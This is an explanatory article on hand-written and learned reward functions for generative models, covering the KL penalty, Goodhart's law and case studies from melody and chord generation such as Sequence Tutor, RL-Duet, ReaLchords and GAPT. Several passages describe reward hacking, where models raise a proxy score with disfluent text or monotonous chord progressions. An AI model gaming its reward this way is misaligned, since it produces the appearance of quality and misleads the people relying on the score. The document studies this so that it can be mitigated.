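# Hand-written reward functions for generative models and the limits of proxy objectives

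## How generative models are trained and where a reward comes in

A generative model is a program that produces new text, music, images or other works after training on existing ones. Engineers usually train it to imitate, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the examples in its dataset. A model trained this way can repeat itself, lose coherence over a long piece, or copy the faults of its examples. One remedy is a further stage of training, in which engineers use a scoring rule to grade the model's own outputs and adjust the model to score higher. When people specify that rule directly, as code, a formula or a weighted list of rules, it is called a hand-written reward function. Such a function usually measures only something close to what people want, so a model can often raise its score without producing anything better.

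### Predicting the next token

A sequence model treats a work as a string of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, musical notes or single samples of sound. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate a work, the program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, likened this to dreaming, since the network treats its own output as if it were real input.

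Training runs the same machinery on real sequences. The probability that the model gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of −log P over the tokens. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Maximum likelihood training fits the model to minimize this sum over the dataset.

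The training loss measures only how closely the model's probabilities match the dataset, not whether a melody is pleasant or a sentence is true. If one in ten melodies in the dataset ends on a wrong note, the model with the lowest loss will also end one in ten of its melodies on a wrong note.

The product is exact under the rules of probability, so a model with perfect next-token predictions would also imitate whole works perfectly. Real models predict imperfectly, and small errors can grow over a long work.

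### What goes wrong over a whole work

During training, the model makes every prediction from real text, but during generation it works from text it produced itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. After one odd choice, the model is working from a context unlike anything in its training, which makes another odd choice more likely. Graves had already noticed that a network with a short memory "has little opportunity to recover from past mistakes", because it can use only the last few tokens, all of which it generated itself.

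The simplest estimate of how fast errors build up assumes that each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that mistakes are never repaired. The chance of t correct steps is then p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find how long a task can get before the chance of success drops to s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The chance of a run without errors falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%.

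Both assumptions are open to doubt. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the calculation is too pessimistic for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because a transformer can use all of its earlier output and its error rate sometimes falls as the output gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That seems a strong assumption for prose, where a later sentence can correct an earlier one.

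Sinha and colleagues also tested this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. To find out whether past errors reduced accuracy, or only the growing length of the conversation did, the researchers rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns overall but were no less sensitive to the planted errors.

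"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, could not complete four steps in a single turn, while its thinking version R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback, describes a large stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in R1's training, so a reward played some part in the improvement. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a written counter that only went up by one stayed reliable in a setting where the running sum breaks down.

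The other difficulty is that the loss is a sum over individual tokens. In a detective story of 10,000 tokens, the murderer's name in the last chapter might be a single token. A model that gives the right name half the probability it should adds 0.69 to the total loss, which raises the average loss per token by only 0.00007. A tiny improvement in comma placement outweighs that. Theme, form and argument are high-level structure, meaning properties of a whole work that no single token shows, and they influence this kind of training only weakly. A model can learn them, but this tends to take a lot of data and a long memory.

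### Early failures, and how far models have moved on

Graves's network is the classic example from text. It had about 21 million adjustable weights, tiny by present standards, and learned from 96 million bytes of Wikipedia. Its output balanced brackets and quotation marks over long stretches and put headings and "see also" lists in roughly the right places. By Graves's own account, the output still made no sense "beyond the level of short phrases". It moved between ballistic missiles, anarchism and Italo Calvino, and included invented but plausible names such as "Lochroom River".

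Audio was harder because recordings contain 16,000 or more samples per second, so a three-minute song is a sequence of nearly three million steps. *WaveNet* (2016) presented a DeepMind model that generated sound one sample at a time and produced excellent speech. When the same team trained it on music, the results were often harmonious, but genre, instruments and volume changed from one second to the next, even though the model could use several seconds of preceding sound. Two years later, *The challenge of realistic music generation* (2018) still found no interesting structure in such samples at timescales of seconds or longer.

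Later systems compressed the audio into far fewer tokens and then modelled the long-range pattern among them. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) traces the development from WaveNet to Jukebox, which used this approach across many genres, and to Google's MusicLM, which generates music from a written description.

Generated text has improved even more. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of 2025 models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, o4-mini, to search for contradictions, such as a character whose name changes or an event with two different dates. GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and 0.09 detected contradictions, or about one for every eleven stories. The weakest general-purpose model had about thirty times as many per word. Errors rose roughly in line with story length. The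 count leaves out any contradictions o4-mini missed, and a consistent story can still be shapeless, so the result is encouraging about consistency more than about form. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that strong commercial models used for long-form writing still suffer from consistency drift.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that repetitive loops became rarer as models grew and their training examples improved, then came back in reasoning models, possibly because the text used to train them is full of backtracking and second thoughts.

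Gross incoherence is therefore a weak reason to add a reward to a large text model in 2026, but a better one when the model or dataset is small. Likelihood also does not measure some qualities, such as correctness or usefulness to a reader, at any scale.

### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. This fits a sequence model naturally: choosing the next token is the action, the text so far is the state, and the model's next-token probabilities are its policy, the rule by which it acts. The reward can come at each step, as when a program grades every note of a melody, or only once, when the piece is complete. Ranzato and colleagues gave the reward at the end for translation, summaries and image captions.

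In each round of training, the model generates some outputs and the scoring rule gives each a number. An algorithm then raises the probabilities of the tokens in outputs that scored better than expected and lowers those of tokens in outputs that scored worse. The algorithm doesn't need the derivative of the scoring rule, so the rule can be any program that returns a number, which makes a hand-written reward practical. Training the model on its own outputs also removes the mismatch behind exposure bias.

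Starting reward training from a random model would be hopeless. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sentences of 20 words, and nearly all of them are gibberish that deserves no reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a model trained by maximum likelihood and let it move away from that starting point gradually. Almost all later work on language does the same.

Starting from a good model creates a new worry, which is that reward training may wreck what imitation taught. The standard answer, in the form that the RLHF Book gives, is to maximise

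E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, if there is one, and y is an output. The letter π stands for the model in training and r(x, y) for the score of its output. E means the average over outputs that π generates, so the first term is the expected reward. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before reward training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

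KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over outputs y from π, of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π comes to favour outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β controls how strongly π is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The whole second term is called the KL penalty. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of this objective to generate melodies and molecules.

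A small example shows what β does. Suppose the reference model writes only two endings for a story, a dull one 90% of the time and a lively one 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for the lively ending and 0 for the dull one. The best compromise between reward and penalty is to write the lively ending 23% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.2. With no penalty, it is 100%. Now suppose the reward is mistaken and the "lively" ending is nonsense that happens to contain exciting words. The larger β still keeps the model from writing it most of the time, and the smaller one does not. But at either setting, the penalty measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model, not whether the ending is good.

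The penalty also discourages strange outputs more than a loss of variety. If a model stops producing half of the reference model's outputs, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is only 0.69 times β. It is far larger if the model writes things to which the reference model gave almost no probability.

### Rewards as proxies

The score r can come from a hand-written rule or from a learned reward, which is a scoring function fitted to data such as example works, human ratings, or human choices between two outputs. The network that computes a learned reward is called a reward model. Either way, the score is normally a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the quality people want. The RLHF Book calls even a reward learned from human feedback "at best a proxy".

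Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In generative models this problem is called reward hacking, where a model raises its score with outputs that lack the quality the score is meant to measure. Gehrmann (2025) recalls in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that early systems rewarded for sharing words with a reference text learned to produce high-scoring language that was not fluent. Early in training, quality may improve as the score rises, but past some point overoptimisation sets in, and the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls.

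A proxy can be optimized without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one output scores in the top 1% of what the model can produce. This is an easy way to improve results if those top-scoring outputs are excellent, but best-of-N finds them just as reliably if they exploit flaws in the score.

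### Sparse data, noisy data and sparse reward

Three different shortages go by similar names in this field.

Training data is sparse when it contains few examples. Graves trained two networks on a newspaper corpus of under a million words, and both overfitted it, meaning they learned peculiarities of those articles that made their predictions on new articles worse.

Training data is noisy when its examples are faulty or biased, no matter how many there are. One of the music datasets used in *WaveNet* held about 200 hours of clips tagged by genre, instrument and mood. The tags were unreliable and often missing, and the team had to merge similar tags and discard rare ones before the model could use them.

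A reward is sparse when it gives the model few scores per output, regardless of the size of the dataset. Maximum likelihood training gives the model feedback on every token, so a 20-token sentence provides 20 corrections. A reward at the end of the sentence provides one number, with no indication of which tokens earned it. A team with only fifty folk tunes can have a dense reward if it writes a rule that grades every note, but the rule helps with the shortage of tunes only to the extent that it contains something true about melody that the fifty do not already show.

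## Melodies: rules of music theory as a reward

Melody was a natural place to try a hand-written reward because musicians have been writing down rules for it for centuries. Programmers used such rules long before neural networks could compose. Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet (2017), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, trace the practice back to the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, the first score composed by a computer. Its makers drew notes from simple probability models and filtered the results with rules. In the 1980s, Kemal Ebcioğlu's program CHORAL harmonised chorales in the style of Bach with more than 350 handcrafted rules.

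A program that composes only from hand-written rules learns nothing from existing songs. A network trained on songs picks up their style, but nobody can simply instruct it to stay in C major. Jaques and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Sequence Tutor*, a method they first called RL Tuner. They trained a network on songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it a list of music theory rules. A frozen copy of the network supplied a second score for staying close to the songs.

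### The network before the rules

The researchers trained the network on melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI format, which records notes rather than sound. They cut each melody into sixteenth-note steps. At each step the network chose one of 38 events: starting one of 36 pitches across three octaves, stopping the current note, or doing nothing, which let a note or a silence continue. The network was recurrent, meaning it read the melody one step at a time and kept a memory of earlier steps. It was small, with a single layer of 100 memory cells.

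This network predicted the next event correctly 92% of the time on melodies held back from training, but many of these predictions were easy because the melodies were divided into such short steps that many only continued the previous note. The melodies it wrote were usually dull and sometimes discordant, with many rests and little variation. Overlong runs of a single pitch made up 63.3% of its notes.

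### The list of rules

Jaques and colleagues took their rules mainly from one page of Robert Gauldin's *A Practical Approach to Eighteenth-Century Counterpoint*, a textbook on melodic composition. In plain words, they are:

- Every note belongs to one key, such as C major.
- The melody begins and ends on the tonic, the home note of the key (C in C major).
- No pitch sounds more than four times in a row, unless a rest or a held note comes in between.
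- Most moves from note to note are small steps, with some larger harmonious intervals among them. Awkward intervals and jumps of more than an octave lose points.
- After a leap of a fifth or more, the melody eventually moves back the other way. A second leap in the same direction loses points.
- The highest note occurs only once, and so does the lowest.
- The melody does not resemble itself too closely one, two or three beats later. The measure is autocorrelation, which would be 1 if the melody and its shifted copy rose and fell together exactly, and the penalty starts above 0.15.
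- The melody contains motifs, which are short musical ideas, and repeats them.

To turn these sentences into code, the researchers had to define what counts as a musical idea. They defined a motif as a bar with three or more different notes. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a post by Jaques for the Google project where she did the work, gives this definition along with the rest of the list. The definition is loose, since sixteen pitches picked at random would almost always meet it.

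The tonic rule has a different flaw. *Automated composition of Galician Xota* (Mira et al., 2023) reused the program to write traditional dance tunes and found that it rewarded the tonic only as the first or last event, so a melody that opened with a short rest and then played the tonic earned no reward for it.

A dull melody can also easily satisfy most of the rules. The tune C D E F G F E D C B C, played one note to a beat, resembles a five-finger exercise. It breaks the autocorrelation rule and repeats no motif, but it stays in key, starts and ends on the tonic, moves by step, never has the same pitch twice in a row, and reaches its highest and lowest notes only once each.

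Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that the rules were not exhaustive, not strictly necessary for good composition, and not "even particularly interesting". Magenta's post calls them "only a first attempt" that someone with musical training could easily improve. The rules were meant to push the model towards traditional structure, and the model had to learn everything else from the training songs.

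### Adding rule points to log probabilities

The total reward for each event is

r(s, a) = log p(a | s) + r_T(s, a) / c

Here s is the melody so far and a is the next event. The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the reference model, the frozen copy, gives to that event. The second is the points from the rules divided by a constant c, so a smaller c gives the rules more weight. The researchers tried several values and reported results for c = 0.5, because those melodies sounded best to them. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every rule's points.

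Suppose the last four notes of the melody are all D. The reference model, trained on the same songs and prone to the same repetition, gives a fifth D a probability of 60% and an E a probability of 2%. The natural logarithms are −0.5 and −3.9, so D is ahead by 3.4. But the penalty for excessive repetition is −100 points, which becomes −200. This brings the total for D to −200.5, while E stays at −3.9. The penalty in effect bans the fifth D, since for D to score higher than E, its probability under the reference model would have to be about 10^87 times that of E.

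The reward for a unique highest or lowest note was only 3 points, which becomes 6 on this scale. That is still enough to make up for a note being 400 times less probable. The problem is that the program gave this reward only at the end of the melody.

### Three ways of using the reference model

The researchers compared three training methods, each named after the quantity it learns. All three start from the trained network and use the same rules.

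The simplest is Q-learning. The network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if it plays event a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the melody with the new event added, and the maximum is over all the events a′ that could come next. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Jaques and colleagues set it to 0.5, so each further step into the future halves the value of a reward. The finished model always plays the event with the highest Q. In this version, the reference model matters only through the log p term in the reward.

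That term is one of the two parts of the KL penalty. Q-learning penalises the model for improbable notes but omits the log π part, which discourages it from putting all its probability on one note. The other two methods include that part, so they maximise the rule points divided by c, minus the KL divergence from the reference model. Multiplying this expression by c does not change which model is best, so c does the same job as β in the general formula for the KL penalty.

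In Ψ-learning (psi-learning), the reward still includes log p, but a smoother sum over all the possible next events replaces the maximum. The finished model plays each event with a probability proportional to e^Ψ, so good alternatives stay in use. G-learning takes log p out of the reward. Its network learns only what the rules add, and the program multiplies the result by the reference model's probability at every step:

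π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) · e^G(s, a)

The reference model therefore takes part directly in writing each melody.

For example, suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 50%, E 30% and A 20%, and ignore what happens later in the tune. If the rules score all three notes equally, Q-learning always plays C, while the other two methods keep the original proportions. If the rules give E one extra point, which counts as two, Q-learning always plays E, while the other two methods play it 76% of the time.

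Ψ-learning and G-learning should in theory produce the same model, because Ψ = log p + G. But a network only approximates these quantities, and the two methods produced very different melodies.

### What changed in the melodies

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies with each model and counted how well they kept the rules.

| Measure | Before rules | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an overlong repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
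| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
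| Autocorrelation after one beat | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |

Overlong repetitions practically disappeared under all three methods, as expected, since the penalty for them works as a ban. The Q and Ψ models also resolved more of their leaps and started far more melodies on the tonic, though more than two thirds of their melodies still started on another note.

The similarly dramatic rise in motifs is partly the same improvement counted again. A bar that repeats one pitch cannot contain the three different notes a motif requires, so a model that stops repeating itself will produce many more motifs even if its melodies don't otherwise improve. Notes in a repeated motif, which would be better evidence of musical form, rose sixteenfold under Q-learning but still made up only about one note in 900.

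Some measures got worse. The original network played 99.9% of its notes in key, and the Q and Ψ models both played out of key more often, although the paper describes them as having learned to play in key. The share of melodies with a unique highest note fell under every method.

The G model did worst. Of its notes, 28.7% were out of key, compared with 42% for pitches picked at random from the three octaves. It resolved fewer leaps than the untuned network and never started on the tonic. Its autocorrelation after one beat was 0.55, far above the limit of 0.15, which the untuned network had met on average.

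The researchers described the G model's melodies as energetic and chaotic, with sequences of repeated notes. They suspected that this came from using the reference model directly, since that model strongly favours repetition. The table shows almost no overlong repetitions for G, however, so most of the repeats they heard must have been too short or too broken up to trigger the penalty.

### Keeping what the songs had taught

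A model could improve on all these counts while its melodies became less like real ones. To check for this, Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the rules alone, without the log p term, and measured the probability that the reference model assigned to the resulting melodies. The average log probability fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38, per event. Since there are 38 possible events, the reference model predicted this music no better than if it had treated them all as equally likely.

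The paper calls this "essentially a random policy" by the reference model's standards. That slightly overstates it, because the reference model gives most of the 38 events much less than an equal share of probability, so truly random events would score even lower. But the drop is large, and nothing in the rules prevented it. The probabilities for all three tuned models also fell from their starting point as the models learned the rules, but they stayed higher than this.

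The listening study did not include the rules-only model, so there is no evidence of how its music sounded to people. Among the models it did include, closeness to the songs predicted listeners' preferences poorly. Of the three tuned models, G had the highest average log probability and the lowest score on the rules, and listeners liked it least. Any model that stays close to a repetitive reference model will also be repetitive.

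### What listeners preferred

The researchers recruited listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each listener heard two melodies, chosen at random from the four models' output, and rated which they preferred and how strongly. The study collected 192 ratings, and each model appeared in 92 of the comparisons.

A Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups' ratings rank higher than chance would explain, showed a clear difference among the models (χ² = 109.5 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). Pairwise Mann–Whitney tests showed that listeners rated all three tuned models above the original network (p < 0.001) and rated Q and Ψ above G, with no significant difference between Q and Ψ.

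This is good evidence, from people who had no reason to care about counterpoint, that the training made the melodies more pleasant. It matters because every other measure in the paper is either a count of the rules used in training or a distance from the training songs. In their survey of the field, *Music Generation by Deep Learning*, Briot and Pachet (2017) judged the results "convincing", though preliminary.

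But the original network was a weak baseline. Nearly two thirds of its notes were part of an overlong repetition, so listeners would probably have preferred any method that stopped this. The study didn't include human-written melodies for comparison, or the simplest alternative, which is to leave the network unchanged and forbid a fifth repeat during generation. Without the latter comparison, it is hard to know how much of the listeners' preference was due to the other rules or to reinforcement learning.

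Human taste also shaped the reward before the study began. Jaques and colleagues noted that they could have adjusted the points to improve the rule counts, but they kept the values that produced the most pleasant melodies. They had chosen c = 0.5 the same way. A higher score on the rules did not reliably mean a better tune, so the researchers had to find a good balance by ear. Another team working from the same textbook page might have chosen quite different values.

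*Sequence Tutor* kept this design for a second test on molecules, with different rules, and later work on melody kept it too. *Melodic Line Generation with RNNs, RL and CP* (2022) describes the method's penalties as "manually-tuned" and pairs it with constraint programming, in which a solver accepts only solutions that satisfy every constraint. The solver guarantees that a melody follows the rules but not that it sounds like any dataset, so the project also used the trained network. *An Internet-based Music Generation System using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) still combines a recurrent network with reinforcement learning, and still describes melodies that follow music theory as a challenge.

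### Why the tunes still lacked form

The rules fixed faults that show up within a few notes. They did much less for the features that make a tune recognisable over a longer stretch, such as a recurring phrase or a single high point, even though the rules covered both.

Jaques and colleagues attributed the poor result on unique highest notes to the size of the reward, 3 points against a penalty of 100 for repetition. Timing was probably at least as important. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a thousandth of its value when the model chooses a note. To count as much a full bar ahead (16 steps in common time) as it does at the end, the reward would need to be nearly 200,000 points instead of 3. The penalty for repetition, by contrast, arrives on the note that causes it.

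The same arithmetic makes repeated motifs hard to learn. A program can recognise a repeated bar only after the model has played a series of matching notes, and at the first of those notes the reward is too far off to matter. Random exploration is unlikely to help either. Even if the model had a one in three chance of matching each note of an eight-note bar, it would match the whole bar about once in 6,600 attempts. The reward for form was sparse in the sense described earlier, even though the reward function as a whole scored every note.

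A larger discount factor would give distant rewards more weight, but it would also be harder to tell which notes led to them. The definitions would still be a problem, because a composer who brings back a motif often moves it to another pitch, changes the ending or stretches the rhythm. A program that looks only for exact copies would miss these variations.

Other researchers have approached form more directly. C-RBM, a system that Briot and Pachet discuss, copies the structure of a piece by Mozart. It records which parts of that piece resemble each other. It then adjusts a new piece until its parts resemble each other in the same pattern, while repeatedly pulling the notes back towards the style it learned from Mozart's sonatas. This objective is also hand-written, but it measures the whole piece at once, and the structure comes from a composer. Briot and Pachet call the results "quite convincing".

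MusicVAE, another system in the survey, builds the levels into its network. The upper level produces a plan for each section, and the lower level fills in the notes. A version without the upper level handled two-bar examples well, but its error rose by 27% on sixteen-bar examples. In a preliminary test, listeners clearly preferred the version with both levels. The network didn't need a hand-written rule about form, but it needed enough long examples to learn form from.

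Mira et al. kept the hand-written reward but wrote better rules for a narrower kind of music. They argued that the original rules gave melodies no discernible style or long-term structure, and chose the Galician *xota*, a dance from north-western Spain, for its regular form. Most of the tunes have two contrasting eight-bar sections, played in the order A A B B A A, so they could write separate rules for each section, with short notes in A and longer, syncopated rhythms in B.

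Mira et al. started with only 496 files, which they split into 712 single melodies. They then copied the training tunes into 24 other keys, for a total of 14,100 pieces. The copies were meant to keep the network from giving nearly all its probability to one next note, which would leave the rules little room to change its predictions. After extensive experimentation, they reported that their training enforced each of the new rules. Those rules came from a detailed study of one dance, and a waltz would need a different set.

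## Accompaniment and songs: rules against rewards learned from music and listeners

Accompaniment is harder to capture in rules than a single melody because every note also has to suit what another person is playing. In a live duet, the accompanist has to choose each note before hearing the one it will sound against. In *RL-Duet*, Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a network to accompany live duets and decided against the kind of hand-written reward that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies.

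Jiang and colleagues learned most of the reward from existing music because they had two objections to hand-written rules. First, no list of rules is complete, since most rules cover only one narrow aspect of music. Second, rules conflict. For example, one penalises a flat melody and so rewards random jumps between notes, while another encourages repetition. Somebody has to weigh the rules against each other, and the right weights differ between styles and even between moments in the same piece.

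### Moving the melody rules to Bach

For comparison, they also trained a model on rules. They used four-part chorales by Bach, 327 of them for training. Any two parts make a duet, with one standing in for the human player and the other for the machine.

The rule-based model was the team's own implementation of Sequence Tutor. It combined a score from a network trained on the chorales with some of the original rules, at their original weights. The team left out rules that did not suit its encoding of pitch and rhythm or its decision to keep the chorales in their different keys. None of the rules dealt with harmony between the two parts.

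The transplanted rules worked badly. The published examples contain very large leaps and a phrase that repeats immediately but is not aligned with the beat. The real chorales average 3.25 pitches per bar. The model averaged almost one more, while a network trained only by maximum likelihood averaged almost one fewer. The model's average distance between successive pitches was smaller than Bach's, so the large leaps were probably occasional.

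Jiang and colleagues left this model out of their listening study because some of its output was clearly bad, so listeners never compared the rules with the learned reward. The experiment supports the objection about weights, since Jaques and colleagues had adjusted theirs by ear for one network and one collection of songs, and the same weights failed on another. It is weaker evidence about how well rules can work, because Jiang's team neither retuned the weights for chorales nor added a rule about how the two parts fit together.

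### A reward learned from the chorales

The learned reward came from six networks that the team trained to predict notes in the chorales from the notes around them. After the model finished a duet, each network assigned a probability to the notes the model had played, and the reward was the average of these probabilities.

Three of the networks used only the earlier notes of both parts. A fourth also used the later notes, which is possible because scoring happens after the duet is over. Another used only the machine's part, to check that it made sense as a melodic line, and the last used only the human part, to check the harmony.

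A single network would score some dull or unpleasant passages highly by mistake. Jiang and colleagues expected networks with different views of the music to score these passages differently, which would lower the average.

They still kept one hand-written rule from Sequence Tutor, a penalty of −1 for repeating a note too often. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cancels even the best possible score from the networks. This was a sensible precaution because the network trained only by maximum likelihood had drifted into repeating the same pitch, and the reward networks had learned from the same chorales by the same method.

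In the listening study, 125 people heard pairs of eight-second excerpts with the same human part and chose the one they preferred. RL-Duet received 58.42% of the 2,000 votes against the network trained only by maximum likelihood. The preference was generally stronger among people with more musical experience.

The advantage is real but modest, and eight seconds is too short to test musical form. The study tested the learned reward and the repetition penalty together. Since repetition was the other network's main fault, the penalty, which was the only hand-written rule, may account for some of those votes.

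### Live chords for pop songs

Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) studied live accompaniment for pop music in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, using 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords. A musician plays a melody, and the model adds chords without access to the next note. Training by maximum likelihood alone gave poor results. If the first few chords did not fit, the model continued its own progression regardless of the melody, a clear case of exposure bias.

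The researchers therefore added two kinds of learned reward for coherence, meaning how well the chords fit the melody:

- The contrastive reward uses one network to turn the melody into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the chords. Training makes the two lists similar when the melody and chords come from the same song, and different when they come from different songs. The reward is the similarity of the two lists.
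- The discriminative reward comes from a network that reads the melody and chords together. It outputs the probability that they are a real pair rather than a random one.

Neither kind needed human ratings, because shuffling the songs produces an unlimited supply of wrong pairs. The KL penalty usually keeps a model close to a copy of its starting version, but here it kept the model close to a teacher that could see the whole melody in advance, so the model learned to anticipate. The researchers also added three hand-written penalties, for holding a chord too long, for silence and for ending early.

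Ten musicians compared short clips in a listening test and preferred ReaLchords to the model trained only by maximum likelihood. They also preferred it to a version trained with the teacher and the penalties but no coherence rewards. When the researchers moved a melody up by six semitones partway through, ReaLchords quickly adapted to the new key, while the maximum likelihood model never recovered its earlier quality.

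The usual measure of harmony in this work is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. This share rose from 37% to 48%, and to 54% in a version that also scored short fragments. In real songs it is 71%.

But the accompaniment became more uniform. The entropy of chord lengths, a measure of rhythmic variety, fell from 2.21 to 1.35, compared with 2.19 in real songs. The model tended to hold each chord for two or four beats, and the paper describes its progressions as "safer".

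A coherence reward encourages this kind of safety. In C major, the plain chords of C and G together contain five of the seven notes of the scale, so a model that only alternates between these chords will fit large parts of many tunes. The researchers' wrong pairs probably contributed too, because every one contained chords from a real song, which left the reward networks with no examples of monotonous machine-made chords to learn from.

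### Adding a discriminator to the reward

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, treated this monotony as reward hacking. Their remedy, GAPT, borrows from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network generates examples and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator improves as the generator does.

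Each round of GAPT works as follows:

1. The model accompanies a batch of melodies from the dataset, choosing each chord without seeing the melody note that will sound with it.
2. The discriminator reads the chords, without the melody, and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that they come from a real song.
3. The program adds up the coherence rewards, the hand-written penalties and a realism reward of −log(1 − D), with equal weight for each.
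4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise this total. It also applies a KL penalty and a small bonus for spreading probability over several possible next chords.
5. In some rounds, the program also trains the discriminator, using chords from the dataset as real examples and the model's latest chords as fake ones.

The realism reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. A progression that alternates between two chords might score well on coherence, but a discriminator trained on many such progressions from the model can learn to give them a low D. This training on the model's output is the main difference from the discriminative reward in ReaLchords, which was fixed before reinforcement learning began and was never trained on the model's own mistakes.

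It is hard to keep the two networks evenly matched. If the discriminator becomes too good, it gives everything the model plays a D near zero, and the reward no longer shows which outputs are slightly better. Frequent updates to the discriminator also keep changing what the model is rewarded for.

The researchers therefore divided training into two phases. For the first 200 model updates, they updated the discriminator after every fifth. For the remaining 800, they updated it only when the realism reward, averaged over the last three updates, was above 1.0. That corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator stayed frozen until the model had learned to fool it fairly well. The discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and 27 in the second.

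Four hand-written penalties remained. They applied to:

- sequences that broke the format for writing chords
- silence in more than 4% of the time steps while the melody was playing, after a short grace period at the start
- stopping before the melody ended
- repeating the same chord more than four times in a row

A model can easily avoid the last penalty without achieving the rule's purpose, by alternating between two chords indefinitely.

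### Was the KL penalty too weak?

The paper claims that a KL penalty was not enough to prevent the monotony. Its evidence is that a version of the system with the KL penalty but no discriminator lost much of its variety.

However, the researchers set β, the strength of the penalty, at just 0.001 and reported no trials with larger values. At 0.001, a model that drops 99% of the reference model's output and keeps the rest in proportion loses only 0.0046 points, while the realism reward is around 1. The experiment shows that the penalty was too weak at this setting, but a stronger one might have preserved more variety.

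### Harmony and variety

The table gives results for songs held back from the training collections and for Wikifonia, a collection not used to train the chord models. Harmony is again the share of melody notes that belong to the chord. Variety is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of progression a set contains.

| Model | Harmony, held-back songs | Variety, held-back songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Variety, Wikifonia |
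|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 36.8% | 29.5 | 36.2% | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, retrained | 48.4% | 21.0 | 47.5% | 8.4 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 | 44.7% | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 | 47.0% | 11.3 |
| Real chords | 72.7% | 27.9 | 78.4% | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought variety close to that of real songs without reducing harmony. When the researchers repeated the training three times, the gain in variety was much larger than the differences between runs, but the gain in harmony was not, so it may be partly chance. Adding the discriminator produced the same pattern with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, raising variety from 16.9 to 26.6.

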